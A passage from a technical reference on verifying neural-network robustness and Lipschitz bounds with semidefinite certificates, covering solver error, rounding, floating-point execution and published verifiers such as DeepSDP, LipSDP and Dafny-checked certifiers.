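require x² ≤ 2 and x² ≥ 2 with x positive, so x = √2 is the only solution. Rounding it in either direction violates one of the conditions.

Kolmogorov and colleagues certify that such problems have a solution. They start from an approximate matrix close to a solution of the highest possible rank, and use it to determine that solution's rank and a set of independent columns. They then write polynomial equations that require the matrix to satisfy the constraints and have that rank. They fix some entries at their approximate values to make the desired solution an isolated point, and an algebra program solves the system exactly. The result expresses each entry in terms of a root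 of a polynomial in one variable, such as t² − 2.

The method solved 16 of 20 small test problems from the literature, both in their original form and after a random change of coordinates. It solved each within about 8 seconds, and the largest had a 5 × 5 matrix. On the other four it failed or exceeded the 10-minute limit, although an older, purely algebraic method solved the original versions of all four in under 40 seconds. An ordinary interior-point solver can't reliably provide the starting matrix, so the tests used a facial reduction method based on numerical algebraic geometry.

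A network certificate doesn't need this machinery, because once d is slightly above the best bound, the set of valid multipliers has an interior and therefore contains rational points.

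## Which neural network verifiers build the repair or the check into the method?

Several verifiers include the correction vR² or a test of the matrix inequality, but their published descriptions don't show how the eigenvalue computation or the test accounts for rounding. The best-known semidefinite verifiers omit both the correction and the test and return the solver's value.

### Verifiers that report the solver's value

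DeepSDP consists of a theorem and a semidefinite program. Fazlyab and colleagues solve the program with MOSEK and report its optimal value as the bound. Their method has no later step that rebuilds M from the multipliers, bounds the violation and loosens d. LipSDP works the same way, with √ρ as the bound.

The original interior-point verifier, SDP-IP, optimises over the moment matrix, according to *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming* (Dathathri, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2020). Its main result is therefore a moment value, which is only an estimate of the provable bound. When Ueda and colleagues compared SDP-IP with the layer-wise verifier LayerSDP, they judged both by how closely the two objective values agreed, not by M.

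The published numbers may well be right, since the slack is often far larger than the error. The solver returns multipliers, so anyone who repeats a run can apply the correction, but the table of bounds alone isn't enough to do so.

### Making the repair part of the objective

Dathathri and colleagues put the correction inside the function they minimise. They first use activation bounds to rescale every activation to [−1, 1]. Let λ ≥ 0 be the multipliers of the network's constraints. On every run, the S-procedure then gives

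```
output  ≤  c(λ) + ½ zᵀK(λ)z,
```

where c(λ) is a number and K(λ) a symmetric matrix, both affine in λ. Every entry of z now lies in [−1, 1], so zᵢ² ≤ 1. Giving these limits their own multipliers κᵢ/2 ≥ 0 leads to the bound

```
output  ≤  c(λ) + ½ Σ κᵢ     if  diag(κ) − K(λ) ⪰ 0.
```

In the notation of earlier sections, M is half of diag(κ) − K(λ), and d is the right-hand side of the bound.

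Suppose the smallest eigenvalue of diag(κ) − K(λ) is −w, with w > 0. Adding w to every κᵢ adds w to every eigenvalue, so the matrix becomes positive semidefinite. With n activations and inputs, the bound rises by ½w(n + 1). Setting w to zero when the matrix is already positive semidefinite gives a formula for all λ ≥ 0 and κ ≥ 0:

```
f(λ, κ)  =  c(λ) + ½ Σ (κᵢ + w).
```

This is the correction with each coordinate measured in units of its own range. The best value of f equals the optimum of the original semidefinite program, so building in the repair does not loosen the bound.

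For the single neuron on [−1, 1], take −1 ≤ y ≤ 1 as the activation bound, so that nothing needs rescaling, and let λ be the multiplier of the ReLU equation. Then c(λ) = 0 and

```
          ⎡ 0   0    1  ⎤
K(λ)  =   ⎢ 0   0    λ  ⎥      (order 1, x, y)
          ⎣ 1   λ  −2λ  ⎦
```

With λ = 1 and κ = (1, 1, 0), the matrix is positive semidefinite and f = 1, the exact maximum. If an optimiser stops early at λ = 0.9, the smallest eigenvalue is about −0.0036 and f = 1.005. Even λ = 1 with κ = 0, where the smallest eigenvalue is 1 − √3, gives a true bound of f = 1.098.

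The matrix inequality is no longer a constraint. Only λ ≥ 0 and κ ≥ 0 remain, and a program can enforce them after each step by replacing negative entries with zero. Every step yields a bound, so the program can stop at any time. To find a direction that improves the bound, it computes an eigenvector for the smallest eigenvalue, holds the vector fixed and differentiates f.

Dathathri and colleagues find this eigenvector with the Lanczos method. Multiplying the matrix by a vector takes about as much computation as a few forward and backward passes through the network. The program never has to store the matrix, and its memory use grows linearly with the number of activations. They estimate that an interior-point solver would need about 10 petabytes of memory for a network with 10,000 activations.

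### What the method achieved in 2020

The experiments measured verified accuracy, the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and for which the verifier proves that no allowed perturbation changes the label. An attack gives an upper limit on this share, because an image with a known counterexample has no valid proof. In the table of selected results, "Adv" and "Mix" mark networks trained on adversarial examples, and "LP" marks a network trained to suit linear relaxations. Each pixel could change by up to 0.1 on MNIST and 2/255 on CIFAR-10.

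| Network | Accuracy under attack | Eigenvalue method | Linear programming | Interior-point SDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected, LP | 81.2% | 80.2% | 79.4% | 80% |
| MNIST, fully connected, Adv | 93.4% | 91.0% | 26.6% | 82% |
| MNIST, convolutional, Adv | 95.2% | 87.8% | 0.4% | not reported |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional, Mix | 53.0% | 39.6% | 5.8% | too much memory |
| CIFAR-10, larger convolutional, Adv | 64.0% | 32.8% | 2.2% | too much memory |

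The two most quoted gains, both rounded, are from 1% to 88% for the MNIST convolutional network and from 6% to 40% for the smaller CIFAR-10 one. The method took up to 15 minutes per problem for the fully connected networks and up to 3 hours for the convolutional ones, on a single GPU.

Part of the gain over the interior-point solver comes from tighter activation bounds rather than the eigenvalue form. On the second network in the table, Dathathri and colleagues verified 83.0% of examples with activation bounds from interval arithmetic and about 91% with bounds from CROWN, a tighter bound-propagation method. On ten examples with the same constraints for both solvers, the eigenvalue method's bounds were on average 0.10 looser than MOSEK's, while the gap between MOSEK's bound and the best attack averaged 0.80.

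### Is the reported eigenvalue a proven bound?

During optimisation, the computed f is not a sound bound, because Lanczos approaches the smallest eigenvalue from above and so makes f too small. On the smaller CIFAR-10 network, the bounds from Lanczos and from a full eigendecomposition differed by 0.14 on average, almost a quarter of the average gap of 0.60 between the verified bound and the attack. An image with a true bound of +0.1 could therefore appear verified, with a computed bound of −0.04.

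The algorithm as printed also returns the smallest value seen over all steps, which favours the steps where Lanczos erred most. Dathathri and colleagues therefore recompute the eigenvalue for every bound they report, using `eigh`, a non-iterative SciPy routine. This took about 5 minutes for a convolutional network, where 200 Lanczos iterations took 0.1 seconds, and 2 hours for the decoder of an image generator.

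The paper calls the eigendecomposition exact but gives no bound on its floating-point error. The method multiplies any eigenvalue error by ½(n + 1) when it computes the bound. For 10,000 activations, a matrix of norm 1 and the pessimistic choice p(n) = n, an eigenvalue may be off by 1.1×10⁻¹² in double precision, which changes the bound by about 6×10⁻⁹. In single precision the eigenvalue error is 6×10⁻⁴ and the bound changes by 3, which is more than most margins between labels. Real errors are usually much smaller. But the paper doesn't say which precision it used to build the matrix, and JAX, which the program uses, defaults to single precision.

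A rigorous version would need little extra computation. Rump's test uses one Cholesky factorisation, which takes several times less work than the eigendecomposition the method already performs. If the matrix has 10,001 rows and diagonal entries averaging 1, the shift c is about 1.1×10⁻⁸, and lowering the eigenvalue estimate by 3c loosens the bound by 1.7×10⁻⁴. The rigorous version would also need to enclose the entries of K(λ) in double-precision intervals.

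For networks too large for any factorisation, Dathathri and colleagues mention bounds on the Lanczos error that hold with high confidence. A certificate based on these bounds would have a small probability of being wrong.

### The same correction with a low-rank solver

Chiu and Zhang (2022), in *Tight Certification of Adversarially Trained Neural Networks via Nonconvex Low-Rank Semidefinite Relaxations*, apply the correction in a method that works on the moment side. They use a Burer–Monteiro factorisation, writing the moment matrix as UUᵀ, where U has at most ten columns in their experiments. This makes the matrix positive semidefinite automatically and greatly reduces the number of unknowns, but the problem is no longer convex, so a local optimum may give a value on the unsafe side of the true one.

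The bound therefore comes from the multipliers that the nonlinear solver returns along with U. Chiu and Zhang minimise the correct label's score minus a rival's, so they need a lower bound. They prove that

```
worst margin  ≥  z₀ + R² · min{0, smallest eigenvalue of S}
```

for any equation multipliers and any nonnegative inequality multipliers. Here S is the certificate matrix and z₀ corresponds to −d. They set negative inequality multipliers to zero before building S, which is the right order.

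The algorithm takes R as an input, and the theory assumes that R is large enough. The program tests this only on the solver's own solution, which can't prove that real runs satisfy the limit. A reimplementation therefore has to get R from activation bounds or from a recursion like the one by Ueda and colleagues.

The algorithm as printed also leaves out the "min" and returns z₀ plus R² times the smallest eigenvalue. S is singular at the optimum, so its computed smallest eigenvalue may be slightly positive. If the computed value is 10⁻⁹ and R² is 10,000, the printed formula raises the bound by 10⁻⁵ without justification. The description doesn't name the routine that computes the eigenvalue.

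An attack on an adversarially trained MNIST network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons showed that at most 774 of 1,000 images were robust to perturbations of Euclidean length 1. Chiu and Zhang's bounds certified 762 of them, taking 47 seconds per image on a laptop. The branch-and-bound verifier α,β-CROWN certified 672 with a limit of 300 seconds, and the best linear relaxation certified 209.

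They also ran the method without bounds on the hidden neurons. It certified 757 images on the same network, but it became loose at six hidden layers and looser than the linear relaxation at nine. With the bounds, it stayed tighter than the linear relaxation at every depth they tried. These results are evidence against Ueda and colleagues' conclusion that hidden-layer bounds contribute little to accuracy.

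### Certifying a tighter relaxation

*(DNN)²* (Zhang, Papalia and colleagues, 2026) applies the low-rank approach to a tighter relaxation called doubly non-negative. It describes each neuron with two nonnegative quantities, its output y and the difference y − x, and gives each input limit a nonnegative slack such as 1 − x. The relaxation then requires the product of any two of these to be nonnegative in the moment matrix.

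This helps with the neuron on [−5, 1], where the box and ReLU constraints alone gave a bound of 9/8 instead of 1. The relaxation now includes y(1 − x) ≥ 0. Since xy = y² for a ReLU, this is the same as y(1 − y) ≥ 0, which repaired the bound earlier. Here the verifier gets that constraint without an activation bound.

With the many extra constraints, an interior-point solver ran out of memory on a network with 11 hidden layers of 11 neurons each. Zhang and colleagues therefore write the moment matrix as YYᵀ, where Y has two columns, and use a nonlinear solver. They can use its solution as a proof only after showing that it is globally optimal, which requires multipliers with S ⪰ 0.

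The multipliers aren't unique here, because many of the nonnegativity constraints hold with equality at the same time. S may not be positive semidefinite for the set of multipliers the solver returns, even when another valid set would make it so. The method therefore searches over all valid sets for the one that maximizes θ, the smallest eigenvalue of S, and accepts the solution if θ ≥ 0.

The search is a semidefinite program as large as the one the method was meant to avoid, and the paper solves it with MOSEK. The paper presents this as a way to show that a certificate exists and leaves a faster search to future work.

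The test θ ≥ 0 is sensitive to numerical error. At the optimum, SY = 0 and S is singular, so in exact arithmetic θ can never be positive and the test accepts only θ = 0. Zhang and colleagues relax SY = 0 and a related condition to the size of the nonlinear solver's errors, because otherwise the search might have no solution in finite precision. The decision then depends on the sign of θ, which is ideally zero and which an interior-point solver computes only approximately. They describe no check on the rounding error in θ.

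The experiments don't show any harm from this. For networks with one hidden layer of ten neurons, the method found and certified the global optimum in 95% of cases, and for the other sizes tested, in 84–100%. It never certified a suboptimal solution. In 0.075% of queries, the bound matched the exact answer but the search for a certificate timed out. All the networks were tiny and had random weights.

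The correction from the previous method would make the test unnecessary. It gives a valid lower bound for any multipliers with the right signs, even if Y is not optimal, so a poor choice of multipliers only loosens the bound. R² must also cover the new variables, y − x and the slacks.

### Testing each layer and falling back

A third design tests the solver's answer and replaces it if it fails. Xu and Sivaranjani (2025), in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, bound the Lipschitz constant of a network over a ball of inputs. They split the large LipSDP matrix into one small problem per layer, which is block elimination, the counterpart of an LDLᵀ factorisation with matrices as pivots. For ReLU layers with slopes between 0 and 1, the pivots are

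```
P₀ = I,     Pᵢ = Λᵢ − ¼ Λᵢ Wᵢ Pᵢ₋₁⁻¹ Wᵢᵀ Λᵢ,     L = √( largest eigenvalue of W_N P_{N−1}⁻¹ W_Nᵀ ),
```

where Wᵢ are the weight matrices, numbered here from 1 to N, and Λᵢ is the diagonal matrix of multipliers for layer i. The bound L is valid if every Pᵢ is positive definite.

The most accurate variant solves a small semidefinite program to find a separate multiplier for each neuron. A faster variant uses one multiplier per layer, and the fastest uses a formula instead of a solver. After each solve, the code tests whether the layer's block matrix is positive definite. If the most accurate variant fails, the code uses the better result from the other two. If the one-multiplier variant also fails, the code uses the formula.

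The program also limits the size of the multipliers. If a neuron stays on one side of its kink for all allowed inputs, its multiplier can grow without limit and without changing the objective. Xu and Sivaranjani leave such neurons out of the small problem, then set their multipliers to a moderate multiple of the other neurons' average. Capping the multipliers can't by itself make a certificate invalid, but the test has to come after the cap because changing a multiplier changes the matrix.

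The test is a useful safeguard against bad solver output, but the description doesn't establish that it is rigorous, since it gives no routine or tolerance and doesn't mention rounding. Xu and Sivaranjani say that the formula has no numerical issues and always gives a valid solution. For a single layer this is nearly right. If σ is the largest eigenvalue of WᵢPᵢ₋₁⁻¹Wᵢᵀ, the formula sets the multiplier to 2/σ, and any value between 0 and 4/σ keeps Pᵢ positive definite, so a rounding error can't push the multiplier out of that range.

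The final step has no such room. For the single neuron, the formula gives a multiplier of 2, so P₁ = 2 − 1 = 1 and L = 1. With F = 1/L², the LipSDP matrix is then

```
⎡  1   −1 ⎤
⎣ −1    1 ⎦
```

which is singular. In general, L is the exact value at which the matrix stops being positive definite. A result of 0.9999999999999999 would be a false bound, and the tests on the layers come too early to notice. A rigorous version would take the multipliers, assemble the whole LipSDP matrix with a slightly smaller F, and run Rump's test once. The matrix has nonzero blocks only on and next to its diagonal, so this takes little time even for deep networks.

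### What no matrix test can detect

Every method above assumes that the constraints behind the matrix are true. The coupled multipliers of LipSDP rested on a false one, and for f(x) = max(0, x + 1) − max(0, x) they gave a singular M that wrongly certified f as constant. A small change gives this M a margin as well. Keep the multiplier of the false constraint at 1, add a multiplier of 10⁻⁶ for each neuron's own constraint and set ρ = 2×10⁻⁶. Then

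```
             ⎡  2  −1  −1 ⎤
M  =  10⁻⁶ × ⎢ −1   2   0 ⎥      (order Δx, Δy₁, Δy₂)
             ⎣ −1   0   2 ⎦
```

The matrix's smallest eigenvalue is 5.9×10⁻⁷, and the shift in Rump's test is about 3×10⁻²¹. The matrix passes the test easily, and a factorisation in exact fractions also succeeds. The certified Lipschitz constant is √ρ, or about 0.0014, while the true one is 1.

Xu and Sivaranjani state LipSDP only with diagonal multipliers, which are valid. However, their review of earlier work says that leaving out the coupling between neurons makes the method faster but the bound looser. This comparison is misleading because the coupled variant can give a bound below the true Lipschitz constant.

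A sign error can also produce a false certificate. Dathathri and colleagues write their constraints in the form g ≤ 0 and, as printed, add the multiplier times g to the quantity they maximise, but an upper bound requires subtracting it. For the single neuron, the constraint −y ≤ 0 with multiplier 1 would turn the objective into y − y = 0. K would then be the zero matrix, which has no negative eigenvalues, so the method would certify y ≤ 0. Their program presumably has the right sign, since the verified accuracy stays below the accuracy under attack for every network they list.

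Comparing a bound with real runs in this way takes little computation and can catch errors. For example, evaluating the coupled LipSDP constraint at the inputs −1 and 0 gives −1, which shows that the constraint is invalid.

Some false constraints, however, fail only on a tiny set of inputs. Xu and Sivaranjani tighten their bound by calculating the range of each neuron's input over the ball. If the range doesn't contain zero, they fix the neuron's slope at 0 or 1. For example, let f(x) = max(0, x + 3) − max(0, x), and suppose x can go down to −10⁻¹⁷ but rounding makes the lower end of the range +10⁻¹⁷. Both slopes are then fixed at 1, f appears constant, and the certified Lipschitz constant is 0 instead of 1. The output changes by only 10⁻¹⁷ on the inputs left out of the range, so the error is harmless here, though large weights in later layers could magnify it. Random sampling would almost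 never pick those inputs. Rounding the ends of the range outwards prevents this error.

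## Does a proved certificate cover the network as it runs on hardware?

A proved certificate does not by itself cover the network as it runs on hardware. Fazlyab and colleagues use the exact relation between layers, xₖ₊₁ = φ(Wₖxₖ + bₖ), in the first step of their proof, but a deployed network satisfies this relation only approximately. Azuma and colleagues also treat the activations as real vectors.

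The neuron y = max(0, 0.1x + 0.7) from an earlier section, with x in [−1, 1], can exceed a proved bound when it runs in single precision, the 32-bit format that PyTorch and TensorFlow use by default. This format keeps 24 significant binary digits, so its unit roundoff is 2⁻²⁴, or about 6×10⁻⁸. Let a and b be the weight and bias as stored in single precision. In real arithmetic, the neuron's largest output is a + b = 0.79999998957. The multipliers γ = a/2 and λ = 1/(a + b) make M exactly positive semidefinite at d = a + b, so y ≤ 0.79999999 has a proof that passes any check in exact fractions. At x = 1, however, a single-precision program returns 0.80000001192.

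The running example y = max(0, x) avoids this problem because multiplying by 1 and adding 0 are exact. Most neurons add up hundreds of products, so the result also depends on the order of the additions. In single precision, (2²⁴ − 2²⁴) + 1 is 1, but (2²⁴ + 1) − 2²⁴ is 0. The library, the processor and the batch size can all change the order, so the same weights can give slightly different functions.

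### Inputs that break a verified property

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, looked systematically for cases where a network violates its certificate when run in floating point. They trained small convolutional networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and certified images with MIPVerify, a complete verifier that uses the mixed-integer solver Gurobi. They ran the networks with five PyTorch implementations of convolution, two on a CPU and three on a GPU. For 32 images from each dataset, they searched for a dimmed version that MIPVerify certified as safe even though the implementation gave a different label to another image within the allowed perturbation.

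They found one in 82 of the 320 cases. Each implementation had between 1 and 7 successes out of 32 on MNIST and between 6 and 25 out of 32 on CIFAR-10. Winograd convolution, a fast algorithm with larger rounding errors, had the most successes on both datasets.

The search picks images where the slack is almost zero, so these failures are not typical of ordinary images. MIPVerify also rounds in its own computation, so the count mixes errors in the verifier with errors in the network's execution. Jia and Rinard also isolated the execution errors by changing one pixel by less than 10⁻⁶, too little to switch any neuron on or off. The outputs jumped irregularly, whereas in real arithmetic they would have changed linearly.

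CROWN, a looser verifier that propagates linear bounds, was safer on the same images. It proved 29 of the 32 original MNIST images robust but none of the dimmed ones. Semidefinite relaxations are usually tighter, so they have less looseness to absorb rounding, and the neuron above has none at its best bound. Jia and Rinard point out that verifying a slightly larger perturbation than necessary guarantees nothing unless someone has bounded the error.

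### Bounding the real output can miss the deployed one

Some verifiers round every bound outwards, so their statements about the real-valued network are correct. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) calls this theoretical soundness and distinguishes it from practical soundness, which requires the bounds to contain every output the deployed network can produce.

The sum above shows that an interval can contain the real value but miss the deployed one. If a verifier evaluates (2²⁴ − 2²⁴) + 1 in interval arithmetic, every step is exact and the result is [1, 1]. This contains the real value, but a program that adds in the other order returns 0. Szász and colleagues prove that interval evaluation always contains the real value, and that it also contains the deployed value if the verifier uses the same order of operations and the same number format. If the deployed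 program may use any order, the interval is too narrow to contain its result for some inputs and orders. Sorting the numbers first doesn't solve this, and they suspect that finding the worst order is NP-hard.

To test verifiers, researchers altered an MNIST network so that it worked normally in some environments and misclassified nearly everything in others. One version was 98.11% accurate in double precision and 0.11% accurate in single precision. Another, run in PyTorch on a GPU, was 0.11% accurate when it processed one image at a time and 98.11% accurate with batches of ten.

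Ten verifier configurations, run on 100 test images, all missed the hidden behaviour in the precision-dependent network and in the hardest of three order-dependent networks, though all ten detected it in the easiest. The hardest network never misbehaved in the eight environments tested, so the failure there concerns operation orders that are possible but were not observed. None of the ten was a semidefinite verifier, but an exact certificate would also miss the behaviour, because the claim about the real-valued network is true.

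### A certifier with a machine-checked proof

Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, removed a different source of error, mistakes in the certifier's code. Their program computes Lipschitz bounds for the differences between pairs of output scores, then certifies an output if the top score leads every other score by more than the bound for that pair times the perturbation radius. They wrote it in Dafny, a language whose compiler checks proofs about programs, and proved that a certified output is robust for every input that produces it. The program calculates in exact fractions, so its own arithmetic can't cause a false certificate.

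The theorem covers fully connected ReLU networks without biases, evaluated in real arithmetic. It takes some standard facts as axioms, including the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality and that a matrix's largest singular value is at most its Frobenius norm. Tobler and colleagues identify the real-arithmetic model of the network as the main remaining gap.

Their work also showed why proofs about code are useful. An earlier certifier, by Leino and colleagues, had two bugs and a rounding flaw:

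- To avoid dividing by zero, it added 10⁻⁹ to the length of a vector, which made the Lipschitz bounds too small for networks with small weights. On one such network, it reported that 98.42% of test images were both correctly classified and robust at radius 1.58. Tobler and colleagues found counterexamples for 8,682 of the 10,000 images.
- It certified any output whose scores were all equal, at every radius.
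- With extremely small weights, rounding produced a Lipschitz bound of 0, so it certified everything.

The earlier certifier also estimated matrix norms by power iteration, which approaches the true norm from below. Such an estimate errs on the unsafe side, as does a Lanczos estimate of the smallest eigenvalue. Tobler and colleagues use Gram iteration, which approaches the norm from above.

*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) shows that the verified certifier's guarantee does not hold under single-precision execution. Murray's search found 30 false certificates for each of three trained networks, but only at radii between 4×10⁻⁸ and 2×10⁻⁶. At the usual radii of 0.141 to 0.3, it found none on ordinary test images, but it did find some after he altered the weights to magnify rounding errors while barely changing the accuracy: 24 for MNIST,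 204 for Fashion-MNIST and 370 for CIFAR-10, which is 7.9% of the certified CIFAR-10 images. These are minimum counts because the search could have missed others.

### Adding execution error to a Lipschitz certificate

Rounding can make two outputs differ by a fixed amount, however close their inputs are. The deployed network therefore has no useful Lipschitz constant, and a larger constant can't make the certificate cover it. Murray keeps the constant of the real-valued network and separately bounds how far the deployed network's output can be from the real-valued network's.

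The basis is the rough error bound for sums from the first section, made precise for n products. If no operation overflows, the computed sum differs from the true one by at most

```
gₙ · (sum of the absolute values of the products),     gₙ = (1 + u)ⁿ − 1 ≈ n·u,
```

plus a minute term for underflow. This holds for every order of addition, which answers the objection of Szász and colleagues about order. Applied to 2²⁴, 1 and −2²⁴, where there are only two additions, it gives an error of up to about 4, and the interval from −3 to 5 contains both 0 and 1.

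Let n be the number of inputs to a layer, |Wₖ| the matrix of absolute values of its weights, and Nₖ a bound on the length of the exact activation vector xₖ. The deployed activations then differ from the exact ones by at most Dₖ, where

```
D₀ = 0,     Dₖ₊₁ = ‖Wₖ‖·Dₖ + gₙ₊₁·‖|Wₖ|‖·(Nₖ + Dₖ) + u·‖bₖ‖ + underflow term.
```

The first term is the error from earlier layers after it passes through this layer, and the rest is the new rounding error. A similar formula for the last layer gives a bound E on the error of the difference between two scores. The last layer's rows for these scores are rounded separately, so their errors may not cancel.

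The certifier requires

```
lead at x  −  L·r  −  (E at x + E over the ball)  >  0
```

for every rival label, where r is the radius. It uses two error terms because it reads the deployed network's lead at x, moves from there to a neighbouring input in real arithmetic, and then has to return to the deployed network. It also checks layer by layer that no operation can overflow.

Murray applied this to six fully connected networks. The table gives the percentage of test inputs certified for single-precision execution. For the last column, one extra double-precision run per input replaces some worst-case bounds with measurements, and the result is still rigorous.

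| Network | Real arithmetic | Worst-case bounds | With measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.74 | 95.50 | 95.65 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 83.65 | 82.16 | 82.98 |
| CIFAR-10 | 46.12 | 18.90 | 32.95 |
| HIGGS (particle physics) | 82.88 | 76.76 | 81.62 |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 86.17 | 85.01 | 85.66 |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 77.75 | 74.06 | 76.24 |

For double-precision execution, the method certified the same inputs as in real arithmetic. For half precision, which has 11 significant binary digits, it certified no inputs. It also rejected every false certificate that Murray had found, and it certified nothing on the altered networks at the usual radii.

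CIFAR-10 loses the most, 27.2 points, because its inputs are long relative to r. Rounding errors grow with the length of the input vector, while the allowed loss in the lead grows with r. CIFAR-10 inputs are about 207 times as long as r, and EMNIST inputs are about 35 times as long. Network size doesn't explain the difference, since the 62-class EMNIST network has the same hidden layers and loses 1.2 points.

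ERAN, a verifier that accounts for rounding inside every product of its analysis, lost far more in single precision. Even with a rounding allowance that Murray deliberately made too lenient, it kept between 1.3% and 70% of its real-arithmetic result on four of five networks. This suggests that adding the execution error once at the end is better than spreading it through the relaxation.

Murray checked the theory in the proof assistant Rocq, though only for left-to-right summation. The Python program that produced the results is not verified.

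### The same idea in a matrix certificate

A brief search found no published work that accounts for execution rounding in a DeepSDP-type certificate. The construction below is original to this reference. It combines the standard error bound with the S-procedure and has not been tested on a trained network.

The simplest way to cover the deployed network is to take a proved bound d on the real-valued network's output and add Murray's E, which bounds the rounding error over the whole input box. E needs to be added only once, because the matrix certificate already bounds the real output at every allowed input and doesn't use the deployed network's output. But E includes the product of the weight matrices' norms, so it can be large for deep networks.

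The multipliers offer another way to follow the error. In the deployed network, each layer computes

```
x̂ₖ₊₁ = φ(Wₖx̂ₖ + bₖ + eₖ),     |eₖ| ≤ qₖ = gₙ₊₁ · (|Wₖ||x̂ₖ| + |bₖ|) + underflow term,
```

where eₖ is the rounding error. The ReLU itself doesn't round. Activation bounds give each neuron a fixed limit q on its error, so e satisfies the quadratic constraint q² − e² ≥ 0 and can enter the matrix inequality as an extra bounded input.

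For the running example, assume a library that might round both the product and the sum. Then q = g₂, or 1.2×10⁻⁷, and the neuron is y = max(0, x + e). With z = (1, x, e, y) and a multiplier τ for the new constraint, the matrix is positive semidefinite at

```
γ = 1/2,     λ = 1/(1 + q),     τ = 1/(2q),     d = 1 + q.
```

This bound is tight, since x = 1 and e = q give an output of 1 + q. The multiplier τ is about 4.2 million, however. Measuring e in units of q reduces it to q/2, or 6×10⁻⁸, but that is close to the error a solver tolerates in each entry. It is therefore better to leave e out of the solver's problem and account for it afterwards.

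That takes only the multipliers the solver has already returned. Let s = Wₖx̂ₖ + bₖ, without rounding, be a neuron's input. For the deployed neuron, y(y − s) equals ye instead of 0, and y − s is at least e instead of at least 0. If λᵢ and μᵢ are the multipliers of these two constraints, the S-procedure's identity loses at most |λᵢ|·aᵢ·qᵢ + μᵢqᵢ for neuron i, where aᵢ is the neuron's largest possible deployed output. Therefore

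```
deployed output  ≤  d + vR² + Σ (|λᵢ|·aᵢ + μᵢ)·qᵢ + q_out,
```

where vR² is the usual correction for a violation and q_out bounds the rounding in the last layer. M doesn't change. DeepSDP's constraints on pairs of neurons would need similar terms.

For the running example, λ = 1 and a = 1 + q, so the bound is 1 + q + q², which is almost the best possible. For the neuron with weight 0.1 and bias 0.7, λa is again about 1 and q is 9.5×10⁻⁸. The corrected bound is 0.80000008, which covers the program's output of 0.80000001.

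The activation bounds must hold for the deployed network. A verifier can ensure this by widening each neuron's range by q before it calculates the next layer's range. Any neuron that it deletes as inactive must also stay inactive in the deployed network. If the input to a neuron never exceeds −10⁻⁹ in real arithmetic but q is 6×10⁻⁴, the deployed neuron may still switch on.

### When rounding outweighs the solver's error

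This example uses the earlier network with four hidden layers of 100 neurons whose outputs never exceed 10, where a solver violation of 10⁻⁸ loosens the bound by 4×10⁻⁴. It assumes that the absolute values of each neuron's products and bias add up to at most 100, every λᵢ is 0.1 and every μᵢ is 0. These numbers are invented but plausible. The table shows how much execution rounding in the hidden layers loosens the bound.

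| Execution format | Unit roundoff | Limit q per neuron | Total loosening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half precision | 4.9×10⁻⁴ | 5 | more than 2,000 |
| Single precision | 6.0×10⁻⁸ | 6×10⁻⁴ | 0.24 |
| Double precision | 1.1×10⁻¹⁶ | 1.1×10⁻¹² | 4.5×10⁻¹⁰ |

In single precision, execution rounding contributes about 600 times as much error as the solver's violation, whereas in double precision the violation contributes about a million times as much as the rounding. Very wide activation bounds can reverse the order in single precision, because the violation's contribution, vR², grows with the square of the range. If the outputs could reach 10,000 and the other quantities scaled accordingly, the violation would contribute 400 and the rounding 240.

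The solver's share is also easier to reduce, because a verifier can require a margin or solve again, while execution rounding depends on how the network runs. One way to reduce execution rounding is to add up each neuron's products in double precision and round the result once to single precision. This lowers the limit q by a factor of about 100, which reduces the loosening in the example from 0.24 to 0.0024.

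If the certified bound puts another label 0.7 behind the predicted one, that label stays behind even after the worst-case loss of 0.24. But a search for the largest certifiable perturbation leaves almost no margin, so in single precision its result doesn't cover the deployed network without a correction.

### What the hardware and software have to guarantee

The error bound assumes that each operation rounds to nearest in a known format, but some systems don't do this. Murray found that TensorFlow replaces single-precision results smaller than about 10⁻³⁸ in magnitude with zero, which enlarges the underflow term but hardly affects the bound. Winograd convolution is a more serious exception because it doesn't compute the plain sum of products that the bound describes. Murray also leaves specialised accelerator kernels and activation functions that introduce rounding error to future work.

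Rounding in an activation function can make a certificate's constraints false. DeepSDP's constraints on pairs of neurons assume that the activation function never decreases. SoftSign, x/(1 + |x|), increases everywhere in real arithmetic, but *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) shows that in single precision it falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to 0.93749994 at x ≈ 15.000003. Single-precision SoftSign therefore violates these constraints.

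Another approach is to make the execution predictable. *TAO* (2025), which describes a protocol for checking neural network computations, mentions reproducible operator libraries, which are slower, and FPRev, a tool that works out the order in which a system adds numbers. *TAO* itself accepts small differences between machines, using tolerances based partly on measured error percentiles. A proof can't rely on these tolerances, because a rare error may exceed them.

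Jia and Rinard suggest rounding deliberately. If all activations are multiples of one fixed step and all weights are multiples of another, every exact sum is a multiple of the product of the two steps. When this product is more than twice the largest possible execution error, rounding the computed sum to the nearest multiple recovers the exact value on any machine. The certificate must then cover the network with the rounded activations.

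Software verifiers can also check the program itself instead of a mathematical model of the network. Manino and colleagues tested eight general software verifiers on 912 small C programs for neural networks and their components. On average, the tools gave correct verdicts on 11% of the programs and wrong ones on 3%, and they couldn't reliably handle more than one layer at a time.
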